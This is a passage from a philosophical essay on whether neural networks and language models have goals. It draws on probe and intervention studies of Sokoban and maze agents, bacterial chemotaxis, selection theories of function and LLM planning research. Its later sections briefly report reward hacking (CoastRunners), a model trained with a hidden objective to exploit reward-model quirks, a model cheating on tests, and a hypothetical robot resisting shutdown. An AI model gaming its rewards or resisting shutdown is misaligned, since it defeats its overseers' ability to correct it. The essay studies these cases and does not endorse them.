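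Taufeeque and colleagues found the same gap in the Sokoban network. They trained probes for several features and then edited the network's state so that each probe would give a different answer. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which is 100 if the probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. It then shows how often the edits changed the network's behaviour as intended, first on average and then when they counted an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked.

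| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Behaviour changed, on average | Behaviour changed, any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was more accurate than the one for the player's direction, but editing the representation it read had even less effect. Only edits to the box directions strongly influenced what the network did. Many of those that failed involved pushes that would have left a box stuck.

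Bush and colleagues intervened on a larger scale. They designed levels in which the player could take either a short route or a long one, and added the weights of the probe to the network's state:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. The arrows also changed to show the long route, so the edit seems to have altered the plan rather than just the next move.

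Interventions can mislead as well, because any large disturbance may change what a network does. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size, which succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the player's route and in 4% to 32% for the box's. The raw success rate matters less than how far it exceeds these figures, because random weights contain no information about the plan. Bush and colleagues also used simple levels that they had designed for the experiment. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise edit, which raised the score of the desired direction to a chosen value and set the others to zero.

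More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Their probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves. After the model had written out its reasoning, its internal state contained less about the layout and more about the next move. The model had no trouble fetching a key to open a door, but when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of games. Its moves broadly agreed with the recovered map. This agreement is weaker evidence than the Sokoban edits, since the map and the moves could agree just because both depend on the same text.

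### How the network builds its plan

An intervention shows that a state matters but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this for the Sokoban network. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so they didn't need probes. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as parts of the plan. When they erased the information these channels carried from one move to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 plan channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%.

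The network extends a plan by applying the same small set of weights at every square. In a simplified version, a box sits at the left end of a corridor, and its square has the value 1 in the "right" channel. At each tick, every square receives 0.9 times the value of the square on its left. After two ticks, the first three squares have the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which amounts to a plan to push the box right three times. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets or let a route turn a corner. The plan is complete when a route from a box meets a route from a target.

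Walls produce negative values, and the weights that extend a plan also spread these values back along it. A route that runs into a wall therefore weakens, and another can take its place. To test this, the researchers changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. When two routes from the same square compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one dominates. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks they trained from different random seeds.

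The simplified corridor also shows why long plans fail. A value that shrinks to 0.9 of itself at each step falls to about 0.2 after 15 squares. The real network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans also fade with distance. It can't solve a simple 16-by-16 zigzag puzzle, but when the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, it solved such puzzles up to 25 by 25. They knew which weights to change because they understood what those weights did for the plan.

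Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal by reasoning internally. They regard the strength of a route as a kind of value the network assigns to it, but their own experiments suggest some caution. When they gave the network two half-finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. The network has no measure of length to compare, and it normally takes the shorter route because a short plan is complete sooner. Its preference for short routes is in this respect like getting the queen out early in Dennett's example. In their earlier paper, the group also used a probe to look for a value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare complete plans before choosing one.

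### Habits, maps and wanting

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the networks have goals, arguing that the Sokoban network has only a large collection of local habits. Each step in building a plan applies a local rule, such as "if this square is active, make the next one active", and no rule refers to solving the puzzle.

The effect of waiting counts against this reading if a habit is a fixed response to the picture of the board. That picture stays the same while the player stands still, but the network's plan improves and it solves more puzzles. A sceptic could reply that the internal steps are habits too, each triggered by the previous one. But through these steps the network takes account of a wall or a target on the far side of the board and discards routes that don't work. If those steps are habits, so is any process made of simple steps, including a person's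 planning, and the argument is again the composition version of the objection.

When Taufeeque and colleagues pushed the network into a bad plan and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This looks like persistence, though they also suggest that the old plan may simply have returned, since their edits changed the state at one square and left the rest of the network's information in place.

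The other deflationary reading is that the networks represent their surroundings but have no goals. When Mini and colleagues edited channel 55, they may only have made the network represent cheese where there was none. Shining a torch on Braitenberg's cart also changes its direction, but that doesn't show that the cart has a goal.

For the maze network, this reading fits much of the evidence. Mini and colleagues recorded the difference in the network's state with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the network was running. The mouse lost interest in the cheese and usually behaved just as it did when the cheese was removed from the maze. Adding the difference did not draw the mouse more strongly to the cheese. A similar edit for the top-right corner did draw the mouse there more strongly, which comes closer to changing a want. Mini and colleagues suggest that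 this edit raised the priority of going to the corner. But they made it by comparing the maze with a version that had an open path to the corner, so it may have made the network respond as if that path were there.

However, a map alone doesn't explain why the mouse moves. Something later in the network sometimes steers the mouse towards the marked square, though the mouse can ignore the same cheese if it is far away. Whether this counts as wanting depends on what else the sceptic thinks wanting requires. The experiments show a state that represents a target and often guides the mouse towards it, which meets Shea's definition. They don't show a separate state for how much the network values the cheese.

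The Sokoban results are harder to explain as a map. In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the record kept by a detective who follows him around the shop. The two may contain the same words, but if the list doesn't match the basket, the man has made a mistake in shopping, and if the record doesn't match, the detective has made a mistake in writing. The arrows in the Sokoban network are more like the list, because they stand for pushes that haven't happened, and when Bush and colleagues changed them, the player's actions changed to match.

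The experiments establish that the network represents its plan and acts on it. They give weaker support to the claim that it represents having the boxes on the targets as an end it could pursue by other means. The network's plans start partly from the targets, and some of its channels mark where the targets are, so the outcome that ends the game helps shape the plan. But attempts to change which target would come next had the intended effect in only 13.2% of cases, even when any alternative counted as a success.

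### Probes for goal-directedness in general

All these studies started with a guess about what the network might be pursuing. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without one. They reasoned that if rewards are available in only a few places, a good strategy has to look far ahead. They therefore compared strategies that suit sparse rewards with strategies that suit rewards spread widely:

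G = P(strategy | sparse rewards) / P(strategy | widespread rewards)

Suppose both sources are equally likely beforehand. If a classifier assigns probability p to the strategy having come from sparse rewards, then G = p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a score of 4.

Xu and Rivera tested a related classifier that separated reward-seeking strategies from random ones in artificial worlds with 10 states. The most useful clue was how often a strategy stayed in the same state, which reward-seeking strategies did less often. They then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from one randomly chosen token in each text and others from every token. A classifier given the models' internal states could tell them apart, and it also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary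 and acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check it against.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only reveal how a network was trained. A model that gets feedback on only one token per text is still learning to predict text, and sparse feedback alone doesn't give it a goal. Training can also be a poor guide to what a network pursues, since the maze network was rewarded for reaching the cheese but often went to the corner.

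Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways, so a probe that works on one may be useless on another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple classification tasks and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

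The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and a layer of ten can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes. A classifier that reads raw weights has to recognise the same computation in any of these arrangements. The Sokoban researchers instead studied the activity of one network at a time, and identified its channels by what the channels predicted and what happened when the researchers changed them. They found similar plans in all five networks they studied this way. This shows that researchers can find such states without a universal code for goals. It doesn't refute the point about different realisations, since all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

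Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can depend on things outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus whether or not she knows it. Langosco's network that preferred the yellow gem closely resembles this mouse. During training it was reaching lines, but colour seems to have guided it more than shape. Looking inside such a network could reveal a state that steers it, but researchers also have to change what is in the maze to find out whether that state stands for lines or for yellow things.

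Their last objection is that a system may pursue a goal without representing it. They cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found neurons in mice that tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal. The Sokoban network is a little similar, because each push removes an arrow from its plan. If a system can organise its behaviour around an outcome just by tracking progress, a realist who insists on a representation of the outcome may be requiring too much. But a record of progress is also an internal state, and researchers can change it to see whether the animal or network behaves as if it were nearer the end.

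### What a negative result would look like

These methods are useful only if they can also fail to find a goal. The clearest failure would be if a network reliably reached some outcome, but editing its internals to change its supposed target affected its behaviour no more than random edits of the same size. A probe that read the target no better from the network's internal state than from the input image would also be evidence against a goal.

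A single failure of this kind proves little. In 2024, edits meant to change the player's direction in the Sokoban network worked in at most 20.7% of cases. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels directly a year later, the figure rose to 53.2%. The earlier result alone could have suggested that the network hardly uses its plans for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also picked up channels that merely varied along with the plan. They also think the new figure is too low, because it includes moments when the player is pushing a box and these channels have no effect.

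A convincing negative result would therefore also explain how the network produces the outcome without representing it. The CoinRun network may be an example. It seemed to be trying to reach the end of the level, but it ran on through the wall, which suggests it had only learned to keep moving right. If researchers found that its state contained no information about where the level ends, or that changing this information didn't affect its behavior, they could reasonably say that reaching the end was never its goal.

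## A bacterium, a trained network and the question of whose purposes they serve

Some sceptics accept that a network can represent a target and steer towards it, but say that the target matters only to the people who built or use the network. On this view, networks lack purposes of their own, whereas even the simplest living things have them. This is the most defensible form of the objection's exclusion version, because it doesn't assume any limit on what arithmetic can do. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case because it swims towards food and biologists have measured how it does so.

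### Four seconds of memory

*E. coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a run of about a second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a random new direction. The cell cannot steer, but its runs last longer when they head towards more sugar, so on average it drifts that way.

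To do this, it has to detect whether the concentration is rising, which it does by comparing the current concentration with that of the recent past. Braitenberg's cart compares the light at two sensors, but a bacterium is too small for a comparison between its two ends to be useful. Clark and Grant explain in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* that chemicals diffuse too quickly across such a short distance.

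Steven Block, Jeffrey Segall and Howard Berg measured how far back the comparison goes, in experiments reprinted in Segall's *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation* (1985). They fixed single filaments to glass, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and gave the cells puffs of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts them as sugars do. Before a puff, the cells turned anticlockwise, the running direction, 64% of the time. After a puff, the probability of turning anticlockwise peaked at 0.4 seconds, returned to its usual level at 1 second, reached its lowest point at 1.5 seconds and was back to normal after about 4 seconds. The rise and the dip had equal areas. The researchers could predict how a cell would respond to a small, lasting rise in concentration by adding up the effects of many imaginary puffs, which suggests that the cell adds up what it has recently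 sensed.

Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, reduced this to a rule. The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and it responds to the difference, apart from the effect of a threshold. That is a weighted sum over time with a nonlinearity. With one reading per second, a simple version is

S = c₀ − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

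where c₀ is the latest concentration, c₁ the one a second earlier, and so on. Suppose two bacteria pass each other where the concentration is 4. One is swimming towards the sugar and has just passed through concentrations of 1, 2 and 3, so its sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The other is swimming away and has passed through 7, 6 and 5, so its sum is 4 − 6 = −2. A bacterium in a uniform solution gets 0, however strong the solution is.

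Clark and Grant's model turns such a sum into a rate of tumbling. With illustrative numbers, it is

tumbles per second = 1 − 0.2S

The bacterium swimming towards the sugar then tumbles 0.6 times a second, so its runs last 1.7 seconds on average instead of 1. The formula would also shorten runs away from the sugar, but Clark and Grant point out that real bacteria don't shorten them. Replacing negative values of S with zero, as many artificial neurons do, corrects the formula.

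The negative weights are essential. Mutants without two of the enzymes involved weight the latest second much as normal cells do, but don't subtract the earlier ones. Clark and Grant calculated that bacteria that counted the whole recent past positively could drift towards food quickly at first, but would eventually gather where there was least of it. If all four readings in the example had a weight of ¼, the bacterium heading for the sugar would get 2.5 and the one heading away would get 5.5, so the one going the wrong way would be less likely to turn round.

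Block, Segall and Berg began their article by saying that such bacteria "swim in a purposeful manner", and many biologists and philosophers would agree. If so, a creature can pursue a purpose using a weighted sum with four weights, the same number as Braitenberg's cart has. The bacterium also has no internal state that represents food it has not yet reached, so it is outcome-directed but not goal-directed in Shea's sense. The Sokoban network, by contrast, represents pushes it will make many moves later. If the bacterium has something that this network lacks, the difference is not that the bacterium has better arithmetic or a better plan.

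### Purposes that come from outside

In his summary of *Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own* (*Mind & Language*, November 2026), Shea contrasts both organisms and AI agents with rocks and glaciers, which have effects but no purposes. In his view, AI agents act for purposes, but at present these are all imposed from outside, whereas a living thing has purposes of its own.

To accept this is to reject most of the "just weighted sums" objection. An imposed goal is still a goal, because the system's behaviour is organised to bring it about. We can predict a chess network's moves from the goal of winning whether that goal belongs to the network or to its programmers, and a torpedo is no less dangerous because its purpose is the navy's. Lawyers can argue skilfully for interests that remain their clients', but they also have their own reasons for taking the work, such as the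 fee. Shea thinks that today's AI agents have no comparable reasons of their own, and that this matters for AI ethics and welfare and for how society should plan for AI.

Shea expects people to suspect him of prejudice in favour of biology, and replies that the source of a system's own purposes is "not organocentric". He thinks AI systems could come to have such purposes, and sees "tiny hints" of this already. He writes that purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way not found in current AI systems, even when they pursue goals their makers don't share.

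When a bacterium reaches sugar, it gains the energy to run its motors and replace its worn-out proteins, including the ones that detect sugar. Its behaviour therefore helps to maintain the cell that produces it. By contrast, giving checkmate does not help a chess network maintain its weights or its electricity supply.

### What is at stake for a cell

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop in detail. A living cell makes its own parts. Its enzymes speed up the reactions that supply the materials for new enzymes, and each of its processes depends on others and helps to sustain at least one more. A candle flame also keeps itself going, but it doesn't make its own components. Jaeger and colleagues think an organism's most basic goal is to keep producing itself. This gives even a bacterium a standard of good and bad, since sugar helps it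 to continue and poison doesn't. They call its swimming an "evolved automatism", which requires no intention or awareness and can fail, because the gradient it follows doesn't always lead to food. In their view, machines have only purposes imposed from outside.

Jaeger and colleagues also make the stronger claim that agency is not computational. An organism has to determine what is relevant to it before it can calculate anything, and they argue that no algorithm can fully capture this. In the bacterium, however, evolution has largely settled what is relevant by providing receptors for some chemicals and not for others, and a weighted sum can describe how the bacterium responds. The experiments on *E. coli* don't refute Jaeger and colleagues, who accept that algorithms can approximate parts of what organisms do. But even if something about the bacterium is beyond computation, its steering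 doesn't seem to be. A sceptic can therefore keep their point about self-maintenance without accepting their claim about computation.

Jaeger and colleagues add that a system that cannot perish has no reason to act, which is why someone has to start an algorithm running. Boudry observes that if nobody asks AI systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". Chatbots do wait for questions, but that depends on how people have set them up. A network that controls the valves in a greenhouse runs all day without anyone asking it a question. Seeds are alive, yet they can lie inactive for years until water reaches them.

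Boudry argues that machines lack the kind of interests that replication gives genes. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving predators, but its genes have "interests" because how common they become depends on whether predators are fooled. A deployed language model has no such stake, he argues, since its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives people. He therefore rejects the claim, made by three scientists he is debating, that AI deception already emerges from training; he thinks only the appearance of deception does.

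The factual part of this argument is questionable. Companies keep and build on the models that users like, so a model that successfully flatters users may well influence its successors. Boudry could reply with a remark he quotes from the engineer Eric Drexler, that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

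Mules are a more serious problem for Boudry. Almost all of them are sterile, so the future of a mule's genes doesn't depend on whether it finds hay. Yet when a hungry mule walks to the hay, its purpose is as much its own as a horse's would be. Boudry could say that the mule inherited its hunger from ancestors whose eating did affect whether they passed on their genes. But if past selection is enough to make the mule's purpose its own, he needs another reason to dismiss a deployed network's training, which also shaped the weights according to the results they produced. Self-maintenance explains the mule's purpose better, because hay keeps it alive whether or not it can breed.

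### Does training count as selection?

Many philosophers think that past selection gives a thing its purpose. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Ruth Millikan developed an influential theory of this kind in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that supporters of such theories use these functions to say what mental states are about, and that they usually allow other processes similar to natural selection to create functions too. Training a network could be one such process, since the weights that steer a mouse to cheese are there because steering to cheese was rewarded.

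Sometimes the parallel is exact. Suppose that 20% of the bacteria in a dish have a mutation that gives them three descendants each, while the others have one. The mutants' share of the next generation is

p′ = p × r / r̄ = 0.2 × 3 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43

where p is their present share, r their number of descendants and r̄ the average number, 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Now suppose that a network gives one answer to a question 20% of the time and another 80% of the time, and that a program scores them 3 and 1. The developers retrain the network to imitate its own answers, counting each in proportion to its score. If the retraining works perfectly, the probability of the better answer also rises from 0.2 to 0.43.

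Most training is less like evolution than this. When a network learns to predict text, the training program adjusts the weights directly, without trying several answers and keeping the most successful. *Learning and Selection* (2008) concludes that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, which is a problem for theories that derive the content of mental states from selection. Millikan's theory also requires things with functions to be reproductions of earlier ones, whereas training mostly adjusts a single set of weights.

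Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of reproduction and allows a trait to acquire a function by helping its bearer outlast others in the same population. This seems to fit a connection that training preserves because of what it does. But the theory still requires a population, which Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Without some such condition, the theory might wrongly assign a function to the hardness of pebbles on a beach, because hard pebbles outlast soft ones.

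A network's possible answers compete with one another because their probabilities must add up to 1, so one can become more likely only if others become less likely. Patterns inside a network can also compete, as when an agent's existing preference for one feature of an object keeps it from learning to value another. So the case for selected functions is fairly good for networks trained by reward and weaker for those that have only learned to predict text.

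### Whose standard of success?

Even if all training were selection, this would show only that networks have purposes, which Shea accepts. To show that they have purposes of their own, a defender of networks could add that evolution shaped the bacterium's attraction to sugar from outside, just as training shapes a network. If an outside origin were enough to make a purpose someone else's, nothing would have purposes of its own.

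The involvement of a designer also does not settle whose purposes a system serves. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding because they wanted help with their sheep, yet a sheepdog that rounds up ducks in a park is hardly serving a farmer's purpose. The reply that breeders started with an animal that already had wants and redirected some of them does not explain what made those wants the animal's own.

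A bird that finds seeds under a certain bush is a closer comparison for a network that finds cheese in a maze, because both come to repeat what was rewarded. Shea can't dismiss the network's training as mere learning, because his earlier work counted learning from feedback among the processes that can give behaviour a function, along with natural selection, an organism's survival and deliberate design.

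He could point instead to what sets the standard of success. The seeds reward the bird because they fed its ancestors, and they feed the bird too. If someone replaced them with beads that tasted just as good but contained no food, the bird would keep collecting beads and starve. Similarly, the bacterium responds to α-methylaspartate just as it does to aspartate, although it can't use the substance as food, so a cell that followed it would waste energy. But if the network's makers start rewarding it for reaching an empty square instead of the cheese, it will learn to go there without being harmed, and when it makes a mistake, the makers lose something rather than the network.

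This seems to me the best reason to deny that selection is enough. Selection can explain what a network's behaviour is for, but the people who wrote the scoring rule set the standard for that selection.

### Goals that nobody intended

This view is hardest to defend when a network pursues something its makers didn't intend. Nobody told the mouse in Langosco et al.'s maze experiment to run to the top right corner instead of the cheese, so one might conclude that this goal, at least, is the mouse's own.

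Theories based on selection give little support to that conclusion. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through holes of decreasing size, so that only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but only because they are small. Similarly, Langosco's training selected a tendency to run to the corner because running there led to the cheese. The tendency's function is therefore still to reach the cheese, and a mouse that runs to an empty corner is malfunctioning, much like a bacterium that follows α-methylaspartate.

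Sometimes developers choose the wrong score. In 2016 OpenAI trained a network to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Training selected the circling because it earned points, although the developers wanted the boat to race. To call this purpose imposed, Shea would have to accept that people can impose a purpose by accident.

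A manager who pays programmers for every error they fix may find that they start writing errors in order to fix them. The manager has accidentally given them this aim, but they pursue it for money, which they want for their own reasons, whereas a network has no use for the points it receives.

Other unintended goals are means to an end that someone did intend. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot sent for coffee therefore has a reason to stop people switching it off. Fourie (2025) analyses such cases with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which covers whatever is necessary to achieve a given end. He treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from their design, training and deployment. Goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources can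 then follow from an imposed end that a system pursues over a long period.

On this account, the robot protects itself for the sake of whoever wants the coffee. Its behaviour during the errand might be hard to distinguish from an animal's, but we could cancel the order and see what it did. If it was protecting itself only to fetch the coffee, it should then let us switch it off. If it still resisted, we would have to look for another goal, which could also have been imposed.

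### What a machine would need

A cleaning robot that finds its own charger already has a small loop like the bacterium's, because reaching the charger powers the controller that finds it. If that loop were enough, some household vacuum cleaners would have purposes of their own, but Shea thinks that only living things have them so far. Jaeger and colleagues would require a machine to make its own parts. A less demanding standard might require the robot to develop its own ways of staying charged and in good repair, and to stop cleaning if that interfered with its upkeep. It is hard to say exactly where to draw the line, and there may be no sharp one.

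Boudry's standard suggests another route. In the Quillette essay, he accepts that Darwinian selection works "in silico just as well as in carbon". The biologist Thomas Ray demonstrated something similar around 1990 with a simulated world called Tierra. He started it with an 80-instruction program that copied itself, sometimes with errors, and the system deleted old programs to make room for new ones. The program's descendants included parasites of only 45 instructions, which reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code, even though nobody had written a score that rewarded this.

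By Boudry's standard, the parasites had interests, because how well they exploited their neighbours determined how many copies of them there would be. But they didn't represent an outcome or plan how to reach one, whereas the Sokoban network does plan but has no interests. A system could in principle have both interests and plans, and both philosophers think people can avoid building one. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Shea argues that developers can make AI systems into increasingly powerful tools while living organisms remain the only source of purposes.

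## Language models that answer and act

Arguments about whether AI has goals are mostly about language models. A chatbot can say that it wants to help, which Braitenberg's cart cannot do, and a language model working as an agent may spend hours on a task and try another method when the first one fails. Neither fact is easy to interpret, because the chatbot learned to write about wanting from texts by people who wanted things, and the agent is following someone else's instruction.

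### Four candidates

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday, then goes to bed. The agent tries a website that is down, finds two others and buys a ticket. The goal of getting a cheap ticket could belong to the trained network, to the helpful assistant character the network writes as, to the program that repeatedly runs the network and carries out its commands, or to the traveller.

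The traveller certainly has the goal, but they were asleep when the first website failed, so their wish explains the second attempt only if something in the computer preserved it. A system that pursues a user's goal can have that goal itself, even if, as Shea argues, it isn't the system's own purpose.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the network from what engineers build around it. The network alone, which he calls a bare-bones language model, only computes probabilities for the next token and does nothing until a program runs it in a loop. Shanahan finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something completely passive. Attributing lasting goals to it seems misleading too, since a single run yields one token, which is not enough to complete a task such as buying a ticket. But a single run can contain a state that represents a later outcome.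 Leela's network, for example, encoded a checkmate before the engine sacrificed its knight.

Goals are harder to attribute to the assistant. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed treating a chatbot's statements as the lines of a character. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and finally names an object that fits all its answers. If we regenerate the last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. The character had an object in mind, but nothing in the computer had determined which one. Similarly, a chatbot that says it longs to see the sea may be describing a longing that only the character has.

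This doesn't rule out every goal a character might have. An actor who plays a waiter in a real restaurant, rather than on stage, and brings people their soup is doing a waiter's job. The assistant that books the train may also be a character, but it books a real ticket, and some state of the network, or of the text it was processing, led to the second attempt. Researchers have begun to look for such states.

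### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the best-known result, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

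To find out, they trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. Each of its units, called features, tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

The researchers then changed the planned word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about a powerful habit. When they also inserted "green", it wrote a line about a garden that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

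The feature affected the words leading up to the last word of the line as well as the last word itself. The model wrote "like a starving" before "rabbit" and "a powerful" before "habit", and each phrase leads naturally to the word that follows. This counts against the deflationary reading that the feature only makes the word "rabbit" more likely, as an earlier mention of rabbits would. So an internal state represented how the line would end and guided the steps towards that ending, which is what Shea means by goal-directedness. Later runs of the network could use this state because attention gives them access to the keys and values that earlier runs computed at the end of the first line.

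Cappelen and Dever doubt that such methods can discover what a model is thinking about. If neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever someone thought of Aristotle, they argue, that wouldn't show that the person was representing Argentina. This is a fair warning about patterns that researchers only observe, but it applies less to the rhyme, because researchers changed the model's internal state and the line changed to suit the new word.

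The planned ending lasts for only a few words, and models don't always plan one. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the same task. On programming exercises, it planned in some cases and improvised in very similar ones. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen compared Qwen-3 models of different sizes in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The models that planned represented a word such as "accountant" before writing the article in front of it, and so chose "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

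Gemma and Claude both multiply, add and apply simple functions, so these operations can't explain why one planned the rhyme and the other improvised.

### How much of its ability a model uses

An instruction from a user can set a goal that lasts much longer than a line of verse. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), measured how fully models take up such a goal. In their tasks, a model works with blocks in a world described in text, for example to build as high a tower as it can. Its measurements of the blocks are unreliable, so it pays to repeat them. The researchers first tested the necessary skills separately and worked out from the results how well the model could do if it used them fully. In simplified form, the score is

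goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

Suppose random choices produce a tower of 10 centimetres, the model's skills would allow one of 30, and the model builds one of 25. Its score is (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75. A weak model scores 1 if it does everything it can, while a strong model scores less if it measures each block once and stops. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, this measure corrects for what a system is able to do.

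Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts meant to motivate or discourage it had only a moderate effect. A model committed to its goal may still score low because combining skills is itself a skill, just as someone who can juggle and ride a bicycle may fall off when trying to do both.

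Because these tests supply the goal, they can't show whether a model would generalise from many trained behaviours to a single aim behind them. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed quirks of these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks, and it also exploited the five it hadn't been trained to exploit.

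Forty-seven separate habits would not explain this. The model behaved as though it combined information about what reward models score highly with a general aim of getting high scores from them, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined what they knew about the lever with how they felt about the food. To complete the comparison, the researchers would have to tell the model that reward models no longer give higher scores for chocolate, and see whether it left the chocolate out. They deliberately trained the model to have this aim, so the experiment shows that a language model can have such an aim, not that ordinary ones do.

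*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, looked inside a model while it acted, as Arghal and colleagues did with their text maze. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks with tests that it could not pass honestly. As its attempts failed, a pattern of activity associated with desperation grew stronger. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often, and when they strengthened one associated with calm, it cheated less. These results may bear on how strongly a model pursues a result.

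Changing the pattern's strength seems to change how much passing the tests matters. But the researchers had identified the pattern from stories about desperate people, so they may have made the network portray a more desperate character, who cheats because desperate people in stories do. The result shows that the pattern affects what the network does, but not whether the network or the character wants to pass.

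### A party in Smallville

In some systems, the goal is easy to find because it is written down in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing file of memories. A program prompts a language model to rate how important the memories are, draw general conclusions from them and plan the day, then adds the plan to the file. One resident's backstory included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other residents, who talked about it among themselves.

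Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the resident's desire for a party with a sentence in her file, and check this against several philosophical theories of desire. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On another, defended by Jerry Fodor, a desire is an internal state that has a content, causes behaviour and largely follows the generalisations of everyday psychology. They conclude that the sentence counts as a desire on both theories. Its role is much like that of the kitchen's position in the delivery robot, since someone could replace the party with a chess tournament and see what the resident organised instead.

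The results in Smallville were less tidy than this. According to Park and colleagues, the residents invited twelve guests and five came. Three others said they were busy, and the remaining four had expressed interest but never planned to go. The hostess's desire guided much of what she did, but the four guests' professed interest had no effect on their actions, so on the first theory they hardly wanted to come. The town therefore contains both kinds of statement, some that guide a resident's actions and some that are only part of a conversation.

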